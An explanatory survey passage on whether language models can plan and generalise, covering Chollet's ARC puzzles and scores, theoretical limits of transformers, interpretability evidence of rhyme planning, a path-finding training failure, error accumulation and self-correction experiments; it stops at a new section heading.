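People who build AI agents use "autonomous" differently, to mean working without human help. Such an agent may still get plenty of outside correction, for example from error messages produced by code it wrote. Kambhampati counted simulators and software tests as verifiers, and he remarked that automated programming had long used methods like LLM-Modulo. By his definition, an agent that fixes its code this way is not planning in autonomous mode, even if it works without human help.

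He was still sceptical of the agents of early 2024, such as AutoGPT, which let a language model choose which tools to call. He thought their supporters confused acting with planning, because a model can call a tool correctly without knowing whether the series of calls will achieve the goal. An agent's success on a long task would therefore count against his broader doubts about agents, but not refute his narrower claim about planning. To do that, a model would have to consistently produce valid plans without an outside checker, including for problems it could not have solved by relying on their similarity to old ones.

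## Chollet: models fail on tasks they have not seen

Kambhampati changed the words in familiar planning problems, but Chollet wanted problems whose logic was unfamiliar too, because he thought preparation could explain a high score on any known kind of problem. He gave his reasons in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which came out before GPT-3, and published it with a set of puzzles designed to be impossible to prepare for.

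### Skill and how a system got it

The paper distinguishes skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring new skills, and uses "intelligence" only for the second. If two people play a card game equally well, one after an evening's practice and the other after ten years, watching them play won't show which one learns faster.

With machines the difference can be far greater. Chollet wrote that developers can "buy" skill by building knowledge of the task into a system or giving it more training data. In the extreme case, a lookup table with the right answer for every situation performs perfectly but has learned nothing it could use elsewhere. We can therefore infer little from a high score about how a system would do on a different task, unless we know how much built-in knowledge and training data the system had.

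Chollet also gave a formula. In outline, it averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty rises as the test situations differ more from those the system practised on. The exact definitions rely on the length of the shortest program that could do a task, which nobody can calculate in general. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests in which the priors and practice are small and known and the tasks are new.

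### A store of programs

Chollet applied this thinking to language models in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (October 2023). He started from word2vec, a 2013 system that represents words as lists of numbers. Taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". He suggested that a large language model contains millions of similar but much more complicated operations, which he called vector programs.

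On this account, a prompt works like a search query. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the request to rewrite in a style picks out a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. "Lyrically rephrase this text" would pick out a neighbouring program that behaves slightly differently. The model can also blend neighbouring programs, so it can produce much more than it stored. Chollet offered this only as one of several useful mental models.

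Chollet explained what this implied for new tasks in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. Patel brought up a school mathematics test on which models scored about 95%. One question gives the fractions of a class of 30 students who are 11, 12 and 13, and asks how many are some other age. Chollet said a model could solve this by finding a stored template, putting in the numbers and running it. He was willing to call that reasoning, but he distinguished it from assembling a new program out of known pieces when no template fits, which he thought language models did very poorly.

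His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of three, "cat" becomes "fdw". Chollet said models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but not nine, although the procedure is the same. He gave no figures. If he was right, the models had not learned a procedure that works for any shift, but they may still have learned something more general than separate cases.

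Chollet thought the limit came from the kind of model. He said that a neural network trained in the usual way is "a big parametric curve" and can only generalise near its training data. To generalise further, he thought, it would need to be combined with a search through possible programs, with the network suggesting which ones to try. He granted that language models generalise to some degree, and that people also rely on memory much of the time.

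### How the puzzles work

Chollet called his puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and later ARC-AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means a system that efficiently learns new skills it was not designed or trained for. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

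Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, show a puzzle in which red objects move up towards blue ones. Here is a miniature version, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red:

```
     Example 1             Example 2             New grid
  input    output       input    output       input    output
 1 1 1 1   1 1 1 1     1 0 0 0   1 0 0 0     0 1 0 0   ? ? ? ?
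 0 0 0 0   0 2 0 0     0 0 0 1   2 0 0 1     0 0 0 0   ? ? ? ?
 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0   0 0 0 2     0 0 0 1   ? ? ? ?
 0 2 0 0   0 0 0 0     2 0 0 2   0 0 0 0     0 2 0 2   ? ? ? ?
```

In the first example, a red square at the bottom moves up two rows and stops under a blue bar. The rule could be "move up two", "go to the second row" or "move up until you touch blue". In the second example, the two red squares move different distances and stop in different rows, so only the last rule fits. In the new grid, the left red square moves up to the second row, and the right one stays where it is because it is already touching blue. From top to bottom, the rows of the answer are 0100, 0200, 0001, 0002.

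Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns and use ten colours. The solver gets two attempts at each new grid.

The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, most of which children have by about the age of four. They require no language or facts about the world. Xu and colleagues list four kinds of core knowledge: objects hold together and persist, some objects pursue goals, small numbers can be counted and compared, and shapes have basic geometrical relations, such as distance. In theory, this keeps the required prior knowledge small and about equal for everyone.

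To prevent memorising, people wrote every puzzle by hand, each with its own rule, so the answer to one should not give away another. Chollet also kept some puzzles secret. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 1,000 puzzles, of which 800 are public and 100 are fully private. Competitors submit a program, which runs on the private puzzles without internet access. Commercial models can't take that test because they run on their makers' own computers. They are tested on another 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which the organisers have not published but have sent to those companies' servers.

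Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it can still practise on millions of similar puzzles. Chollet told Patel that such practice might work, and that some of his puzzles were more alike than he had intended.

### The scores before o3

GPT-3 solved none of the public test puzzles in 2020. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored near zero and that GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, set up ARC Prize to run competitions on the puzzles.

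Chollet and colleagues report these results for 2024. The models in the first four rows all received the same prompt, with the puzzle as text, and answered directly.

| Solver | Semi-private puzzles | Public test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |
| o1-preview (an early reasoning model) | 18% | 21% |
| GPT-4o writing and testing programs | 43% | 42% |

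The 5% that people usually quote understates what language models could do at the time, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly three times as much. The climb from 0% to 5% also compares scores on different sets of puzzles. GPT-4o got 9% on the public set, where GPT-3 got zero. All four models did better on the public puzzles, perhaps because some had seen them in training or because those puzzles were easier.

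People did far better. The first two to try the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and Chollet told Patel that online workers averaged about 85%. Patel doubted that such workers were typical of people in general, but the gap would still be very large if the average person scored somewhat lower.

The last row of the table comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. His system had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs, and had the model repair the most promising failures. A program that reproduced the examples could then be used on the new grid. This method raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%, and it is close to Kambhampati's proposal that a model propose answers and a program check them. GPT-4o could evidently write many of the right programs, but could not reliably find the right answer in one attempt. Chollet had long recommended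 combining networks with program search, so this result supports his view more than it refutes it.

Another method was test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights using the examples in each puzzle before it answers. Jack Cole, who helped pioneer this for ARC, was scoring about 35% with a small model when Chollet spoke to Patel. Chollet said that without the adjustment the score was 1% or 2%. He concluded that the usual practice of prompting a frozen model left out the learning that new tasks require. But Cole's model had also been trained on millions of generated puzzles, so this kind of task was not new to it.

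A respectable score didn't require much intelligence in Chollet's sense, either. In 2020, the winning program got about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations. All that year's entries together solved 49% of the private puzzles, so brute force could solve about half of the test.

### Whether the models could see the puzzles

Patel objected that a person looks at coloured shapes while a language model gets a string of numbers, which a person would struggle with too. Chollet replied that the grids are small and easy to write out as text. He said a model trained on some of the puzzles could solve slight variations of them, so it had no real trouble reading the grids. He thought the difficulty was that each puzzle was new.

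Xu and colleagues found evidence for Patel's side. Text runs along rows, so it keeps the squares of a horizontal object together but scatters those of a vertical one. On one type of puzzle, GPT-4 solved 46 out of 50 with horizontal objects and 1 out of 50 with vertical objects. When another program listed the objects for it, GPT-4 solved 48 of the horizontal puzzles and 49 of the vertical ones. The rules were no more familiar, so in this case GPT-4's trouble was mostly with reading the grid.

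But trouble reading the grids can't explain all the failures. On 50 of the easiest ARC puzzles, the list of objects raised the number GPT-4 solved only from 13 to 23. That gain may overstate how much reading mattered, because the program that made the list divided each grid in the way that best suited the puzzle's solution. An older search program with just 15 operations had solved all 50.

Giving the models pictures didn't help at the time. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, solved only 2 of the 50. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell (2023) also found that it did much worse than the text-only version on simpler puzzles. These results count against the suggestion that a picture would be enough, but GPT-4V may simply have been bad at reading pictures.

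*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced those simpler puzzles, grouping them by concept to test whether a solver could use the same idea in different settings. People did much better than GPT-4 on these too, so the gap did not depend on Chollet's choice of puzzles. The puzzles still used coloured grids, though, and Patel suspected that people come to them with relevant practice. Someone who has played Pong, for example, has already seen things bounce off walls, which Chollet counted as core knowledge.

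### Whether one test shows a general limit

Poor results on coloured grids don't show that a model can't adapt to anything new. Patel's best counterexample was Gemini 1.5, which could translate into a language with fewer than 200 speakers after Google gave it a grammar book and a dictionary. Chollet assumed that the model was reusing a suitable template from its training data.

That may be true, but it makes the program-store account very hard to test, because any success on a new task can count as evidence that the task wasn't really new. ARC was valuable because Chollet committed in advance to a set of tasks he considered new. Gemini 1.5 could pick up something from a language textbook, yet it scored only 4.5% on these puzzles, which most people find easy. The safest conclusion is that models of the time adapted much better to some kinds of new task than to others.

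### What Chollet would have accepted

When Patel asked what would change his mind about language models, Chollet said he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new to it.

Chollet said that if a language model scored 80% on ARC, AI would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI, provided that the model's makers hadn't trained it on material meant to anticipate the test. He accepted teaching the model core knowledge and letting it write and run programs, but he considered it cheating to generate millions of puzzles in the hope that some would resemble the hidden ones. He said that solving ARC without cheating would probably not be AGI in itself but would be a huge milestone, because it would mean a machine could work out a program from two or three examples.

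The competition's grand prize required a score of 85% on the private puzzles, with limited computing power and a published method. A company could therefore show that its model adapts to new puzzles and still be far from winning the prize, if the model needed much more computing power than the rules allowed.

Chollet was also "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so six months later, if one counts it as a language model and accepts how OpenAI trained it. He also said that there would be more software engineers in five years, and that an employer who unknowingly hired a language model as a programmer would probably notice on the first day.

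In ARC Prize's December 2024 announcement of the o3 result, Chollet gave a stricter test for AGI. He said it will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A model that fails a newer set of puzzles fails this test, but it may still have shown the ability to adapt that he said in June was missing.

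## The opposing view: prediction can require looking ahead

People who disagreed with the critics thought that predicting text was much harder than it sounds. In interviews in March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that a model has to understand what produced a text to predict it well enough. His best-known example is a detective novel in which the detective announces on the last page who committed the crime, and the next word is a name. A model that has learned the style of detective novels can tell that a name is coming, but following the clues helps it give the right name a high probability.

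The argument extends to planning because many writers plan. The novelist probably chose the murderer before writing the first chapter, so early sentences depend on a decision revealed only at the end. A model that can guess the decision will predict those sentences better than one that can't, and training rewards better predictions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, added in "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (April 2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. A model that sees only the product has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is far harder. Likewise, a scientist writes a results section from the results, while a model predicting that section has to work out what they were. The training task can therefore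 reward abilities beyond any human's.

This argument concerns what very good prediction would require, and real models may predict much less well. Training barely penalises a model for failing to factor large numbers, because lists of such numbers are a tiny part of the text. A model can also improve its predictions a great deal by learning grammar, topics and style, without following any clues. LeCun could therefore accept Sutskever's argument and still deny that real training produces prediction that good.

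Some early evidence suggested that training a network to predict can give it part of a world model. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues studied a network that predicted moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the current board inside the network, and altered this representation to test whether the network used it. But a world model in LeCun's sense also has to predict the positions that other possible moves would lead to, and *Before the Choice* points out that representing the current board is not the same as doing that.

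In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI, but they also listed weak planning as a limit of generating text one token at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite the Microsoft paper for failures in arithmetic, summarising and writing poems and stories. One task was to write a poem whose last line repeats the words of the first in reverse order. This requires a first line that also makes sense backwards, and GPT-4 failed to choose one. It did much better at short calculations when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer at once.

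### What a fixed amount of computation allows

LeCun and Kambhampati both objected that a language model does a fixed amount of computation per token. Kambhampati argued that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own" (quoted in Maar, Paperno and colleagues, *What's the plan?*, 2026).

Complexity theory, which studies how much work different problems require, gives a fairly exact answer to this. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) combined earlier results with new proofs to work out what a transformer can compute if it writes a given number of tokens before answering. In the table, *n* is the length of the question.

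| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a shallow, highly parallel circuit can solve |
| About log *n* | Slightly more, but still not whether a network of one-way streets connects two places |
| About *n* | At least everything that needs only a fixed amount of memory and one pass through the question |
| A polynomial number, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

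(The limits in the first two rows depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe.)

Suppose someone swaps five cups around on a table and asks where each one ends up. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, but a network that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers to track them. A deeper network can track a longer list of swaps, but if the conjectures are right, no single network can track lists of every length. A model that writes down the positions after each swap avoids this limit, because each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap.

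The general proof uses the same idea. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any algorithm by moving along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer imitates one by writing a token for each step the machine takes. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the machine's past moves to get its current position, then retrieves the symbol last written there. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of tokens.

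The fixed-computation argument therefore applies to immediate answers, but not to autoregressive models in general. Writing more tokens has practical limits, though: for a question of 1,000 tokens, writing *n*³ tokens would mean writing a billion. The positive results also assume a small change to the standard network design and an idealised form of attention, the part of a transformer that looks back at earlier tokens.

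More importantly, the theorems don't show what a model will learn in training. To prove that a transformer can compute something, it is enough to show that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal constructed theirs by hand. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each meant to improve the predictions a little, and it may never reach suitable weights if getting partway there doesn't improve the predictions. To find out whether language models learn to look ahead, researchers have to examine trained models.

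### A rhyme chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, writes rhyming couplets. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce this by starting a sensible sentence and choosing a rhyme only at the end. Anthropic says the researchers expected to find roughly this.

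The researchers had trained a second network to reproduce much of Claude's internal processing using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Many features represent something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyming sound. They started from the word "rabbit" and traced which features had contributed to it. Some of the most important were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

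This trail runs through the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and the words before it changed to "His hunger was a powerful". When they suppressed the rhyming sound instead, the line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. They could also make Claude aim for "green", a word taken from another poem. These last changes had an effect only when made at the line break.

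The planned word also influenced the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison that can end in an animal.

To see how often this worked, the group inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In one poem, Claude had originally followed the first line, "The silver moon casts its gentle light", with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

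The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not have planned the others, or the method may have missed the plans. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, across all kinds, and they published the successes. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude plans, but good evidence that it sometimes does. At least one autoregressive model can choose a word several tokens in advance and then write towards it, so LeCun's view that language models don't work out what to say before saying it is wrong in this case.

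### How far ahead other models look

Researchers can often read something about later tokens from a model's internal state, but this alone doesn't show planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The model needs no plan to do this, even though its later output is easy to predict. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write both that word and earlier words that lead up to it.

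Choosing between "a" and "an" is a very small example of looking ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" because the next word is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the Qwen-3 family. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest, with 14 billion weights, got "an" right more than 80% of the time. Suppressing the features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that the word after the article can be predicted from a model's internal state just before the model writes the article. The researchers' top five predictions included that word about 90% of the time.

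The results for poems are mixed. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They compared a model's average internal state at the end of lines with different rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added the difference to that state as the model completed a new poem. This changed one of Gemma 2's lines from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also took second lines the models had written, removed the last word and everything before the line, and had the models fill in the missing word. The models chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading towards it. Maar and colleagues concluded that this kind of planning is universal and occurs even in models with a billion weights.

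Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. These models usually started the second line without much of a plan and, near the end, looked back for the rhyming sound. Changing the sound often changed the rhyme, but the words before it did not fit the new rhyme any better. The largest model did sometimes plan a short phrase in advance, such as "in the night".

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. They could predict the rhyme from the larger models' internal state at the line break. But when they replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, at best 63% of the time over five pairs of poems. The change had no effect on models such as Llama-3.1-70B, which took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's predictions of the token eight places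 ahead were no more accurate than guessing common words.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. If researchers change a model's internal representation of the first line's last word, the rhyme will change even if the model doesn't start to select a rhyme until the end of the second line. This weakens some of the evidence from Maar and colleagues. Their fill-in test is more convincing, but a model could pass it by planning only the last few words. The open models may therefore plan a phrase ahead more often than a whole line. This fits the earlier studies summarised in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which found that how far ahead researchers can predict a model's output depends on the task.

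Reasoning models also seem to set the length of their reasoning in advance. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a model's internal state before it wrote anything to predict how much it would write about a mathematics problem. In one test the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.84, and the researchers could make the reasoning longer or shorter by altering that state. But the state might only reflect an estimate of how hard the problem is, so these results don't show that the model has already worked out any of the steps.

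### A puzzle that training fails to teach

The best counter-evidence comes from the path-finding task that Bachmann and Nagarajan designed. In this small version, two paths leave point 7:

```
7 → 2 → 9 → 4
7 → 5 → 1 → 8
```

The model gets the arrows in this picture as a list in random order (1→8, 7→2, 9→4, 7→5, 2→9, 5→1), along with the start, 7, and the goal, 4. It has to write the path 7, 2, 9, 4.

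Only the step after 7 involves a choice, and that choice is easy if you work backwards from 4. The only arrow into 4 comes from 9, and the only arrow into 9 comes from 2, so 2 must come after 7.

But in ordinary training the model is always given the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. When it has to predict 9, it already has 7 and 2, so it only needs to find the arrow that starts at 2 and copy the number at the other end. It can get from 9 to 4 in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that Kambhampati also mentioned, because the correct answer so far acts as a cue.

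Once the model has learned this shortcut, the only thing left to learn is how to choose between 2 and 5. Partial progress doesn't improve that choice. If the model learned to step back from 4 to 9 but no further, it would still be guessing. With four steps and ten possible operations for each, there would be 10,000 combinations to search, and only the right one would improve the score. The model could have learned to work backwards gradually from the later tokens, since finding 9 from the goal takes one step backwards and finding 2 takes another. But the shortcut already predicts those later tokens, so training on them no longer pushes the model to learn the backward steps.

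Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs until the models got every training example right. On new graphs of the same shape, the models picked the first step at random, so they succeeded about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When given a random first step, they almost always followed that path to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

The same networks learned the task when they were trained to write the path backwards from the goal. In another version, the researchers made the shortcut impossible by replacing the preceding part of the correct answer with meaningless tokens. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most of the others the models couldn't learn even the training examples. The successes show that the networks could represent a solution that ordinary training didn't find.

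Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected, without experimental evidence, that something similar happens with stories. A novelist may invent a backstory before writing the conflict it explains. If a model is always given the correct conflict and backstory before predicting the ending, it could learn to write plausible endings without learning to plan the parts together.

### How general the failure is

Later work has confirmed the original result but made it look less general. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found that ordinary training still failed on graphs with as few as nine points, but that training could succeed after small changes, such as hiding or replacing some of the preceding tokens of the correct answer. These methods worked less well on larger graphs. Frydenlund concluded that the broader claim about planning was unfounded, or at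 least extremely limited. *Looking beyond the next token* describes a method that changes only the training data, by inserting a later point on the path as a subgoal.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained some models to predict one extra token at each step. These models reached 100% accuracy on graphs with two paths, while models with ordinary training stayed at 50% however much data they were given. The models trained to predict an extra token still wrote one token at a time. Training of this kind is already common, and the group names DeepSeek-V3 as one leading model that used it. The benefit varied a lot between tasks. On a standard logic problem, predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy from 10% to 87%, but on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

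The group also tried graphs where the path divides at every step, so copying the next arrow no longer works. Models with ordinary next-token training did begin to learn this version. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the original task a "textbook adversarial example". That seems fair, because the task offers a shortcut at every step except the one that matters. Varied training text contains many problems that don't have this structure.

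In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps ahead models could plan on such graphs without writing anything down. They asked only for the first step, and counted a model as successful if it did detectably better than chance. A tiny transformer with 1.6 million weights learned to look three steps ahead. GPT-4o, which is far larger, reached five after extra training. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off, reached seven when the prompt included solved examples. Some models could solve problems requiring more steps than the ones they had learned from, up to eight, but all of them failed as the number of steps grew.

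Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards before answering. After only 20 updates to the weights, the models could look twenty steps ahead, the most the researchers tried. The limit on planning without writing isn't absolute, since an earlier study taught small transformers to look at least 15 steps ahead by mixing easy problems with hard ones. But making the models much larger had helped surprisingly little.

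Other kinds of training may encourage more planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training makes planning less necessary because a model that would have written "a" instead of "an" still receives the correct word before its next prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so looking ahead to avoid them may be more useful.

### What is left of "cannot plan"

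Autoregressive models would be unable to plan in principle only if something they all share prevented it. A fixed amount of computation per token does not prevent planning in a model that can write intermediate steps. Next-token training can stop a model from learning to look ahead, but only on certain tasks, and developers can change the training without changing how the model generates text. Claude's rhyme about the rabbit also refutes the strongest version of the claim, that a model writing one token at a time cannot plan beyond the next one.

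The rabbit example doesn't refute Kambhampati, who was mainly concerned with problems like Blocksworld, where the steps interfere with each other in a way that they don't in a short line about a rabbit. The experiments also showed that models plan only a few steps ahead when they can't write anything down, so a model solving a long problem will probably have to do most of its planning in text. It can then take many more steps, but each one builds on what it has already written, including any uncorrected mistakes.

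## Whether mistakes accumulate or get corrected

A model that plans in text builds on its own earlier steps, including any mistakes. LeCun's formula, $(1-e)^n$, gives the chance that an answer of $n$ steps is correct if every step has the same chance $e$ of an error and the model never corrects one. Neither assumption has held up in experiments, though the results don't always favour the models.

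### A process that can recover

The simplest alternative to LeCun's formula is a process with two states. While the model is on track, each step takes it off track with probability $e$. While it is off track, each step brings it back with probability $r$. If $p_n$ is the probability of being on track after $n$ steps, then

$$p_{n+1} = (1-e)\,p_n + r\,(1-p_n)$$

For a model that starts on track, this works out as

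$$p_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n$$

The last term shrinks towards zero, so the chance that the model is on track approaches $r/(e+r)$. LeCun's formula is the special case where $r = 0$. The table shows the chance of being on track when $e = 0.001$.

| Steps | No recovery | $r = 0.001$ | $r = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 50% | 91% |

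Recovery in the last column takes 100 steps on average, but at each step it is ten times as likely as a new error, which keeps the model on track about 91% of the time. Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* proposes testing this process as an alternative to LeCun's, and suggests that an outside checker could provide the recovery.

Some errors can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong person, deleting the only copy of a file or submitting an answer that can't be withdrawn. A repairable error also becomes permanent if the model doesn't notice it before the task ends. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) allows for this by describing an agent's run as a series of moves between states, with two states, success and failure, that the run can't leave once it reaches them.

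If some errors in the example are permanent, the success rate again falls exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly, at a rate that depends on how rare permanent errors are. If one error in a hundred is permanent, about 90% of runs get through 10,000 steps without a permanent error, and about 37% get through 100,000.

Whether mistakes accumulate depends partly on the task. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derived a decline in reliability even faster than exponential, because text that has drifted from the target makes further errors more likely. If only the meaning matters, a paraphrase causes no drift. Drift begins when the model commits to a meaning from which it can't get back to the right answer. The result therefore assumes permanent errors, as LeCun's does, and doesn't show how common they are. Majumdar also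 argues that occasional outside checks can slow the drift if a checker can test small parts of the answer separately, which is easier with a program than with a poem.

### Asking a model to check its own work

In 2023, researchers usually tested whether a model could correct its own mistakes by asking it for an answer, then a review of that answer, then a new answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this intrinsic self-correction when the model had no outside help. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

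| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviewing only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the answer was right. The model therefore couldn't replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and on multiple-choice questions it could reach the correct answer by elimination. Some earlier papers had reported successful self-correction after using the answer key this way. The improvement disappeared when the model had to decide without the key whether to change its answer.

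A model's score can fall after a review even if the review corrects some mistakes. GPT-4 began with about 21 right answers on GSM8K for every wrong one. Even if a review had corrected half of the wrong answers, spoiling one right answer in 40 would have cancelled the gain. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse on this test, but it also started with three times as many right answers as wrong ones. Still, a model that could tell its right answers from its wrong ones would not have changed the right ones.

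The wording of the request mattered too. GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 88% when the researchers asked it to report any serious problems, which may have encouraged it to find some. When they only asked it to verify the answer and explain, the score fell to 91%, a difference of one question in 200. None of the wordings they tried raised the score.

Kambhampati's group ran similar experiments on planning in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023). GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 Blocksworld problems in a single attempt. When GPT-4 also checked each plan and gave itself feedback, for up to 15 rounds, the total rose to 55. When the plan validator VAL did the checking instead, as in the group's LLM-Modulo design, the total was 88.

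GPT-4 did better with self-critique than with a single attempt, though the researchers noted that the extra attempts might explain this. The paper's abstract says self-critique appears to "diminish" performance, but that is true only in comparison with VAL.

GPT-4 was a poor judge of its plans. It approved 92 of the 100 final plans, and 38 of those 92 (41%) were invalid. The researchers also reported that GPT-4 approved 84% of invalid plans (38 out of 45), but that figure is misleading as a general measure of its judgement. It covers only final plans, and the process normally ended when GPT-4 approved a plan, so the figure leaves out roughly 250 plans that GPT-4 had rejected earlier.

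The group then tested GPT-4 on two tasks whose answers are especially easy to check, Game of 24 and graph colouring, as well as on Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*). In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 give 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8). In graph colouring, the solver colours a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour, and a checker only has to compare each connected pair. Self-critique made the results worse in almost every case, and more rounds made them worse still. GPT-4 now made the opposite mistake and often rejected its own correct answers.

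An outside checker, by contrast, improved the results on every task. Most of the gain remained even when GPT-4 received no criticism and was just asked the original question repeatedly until the checker accepted an answer. The group concluded that the benefit came mainly from the checker picking out good answers, and that the criticism helped GPT-4 little. The earlier Blocksworld experiment is less clear on this. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when VAL reported only whether a plan was valid, and 43 when VAL also described the first error. The difference could be chance, or the criticism may have helped a little.

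Many researchers had expected self-critique to work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati's group argued that this doesn't matter if the model retrieves its verdict the same way it retrieves its answer, without carrying out the check. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that nobody had trained GPT-4 to check its work well.

### Training a model to go back

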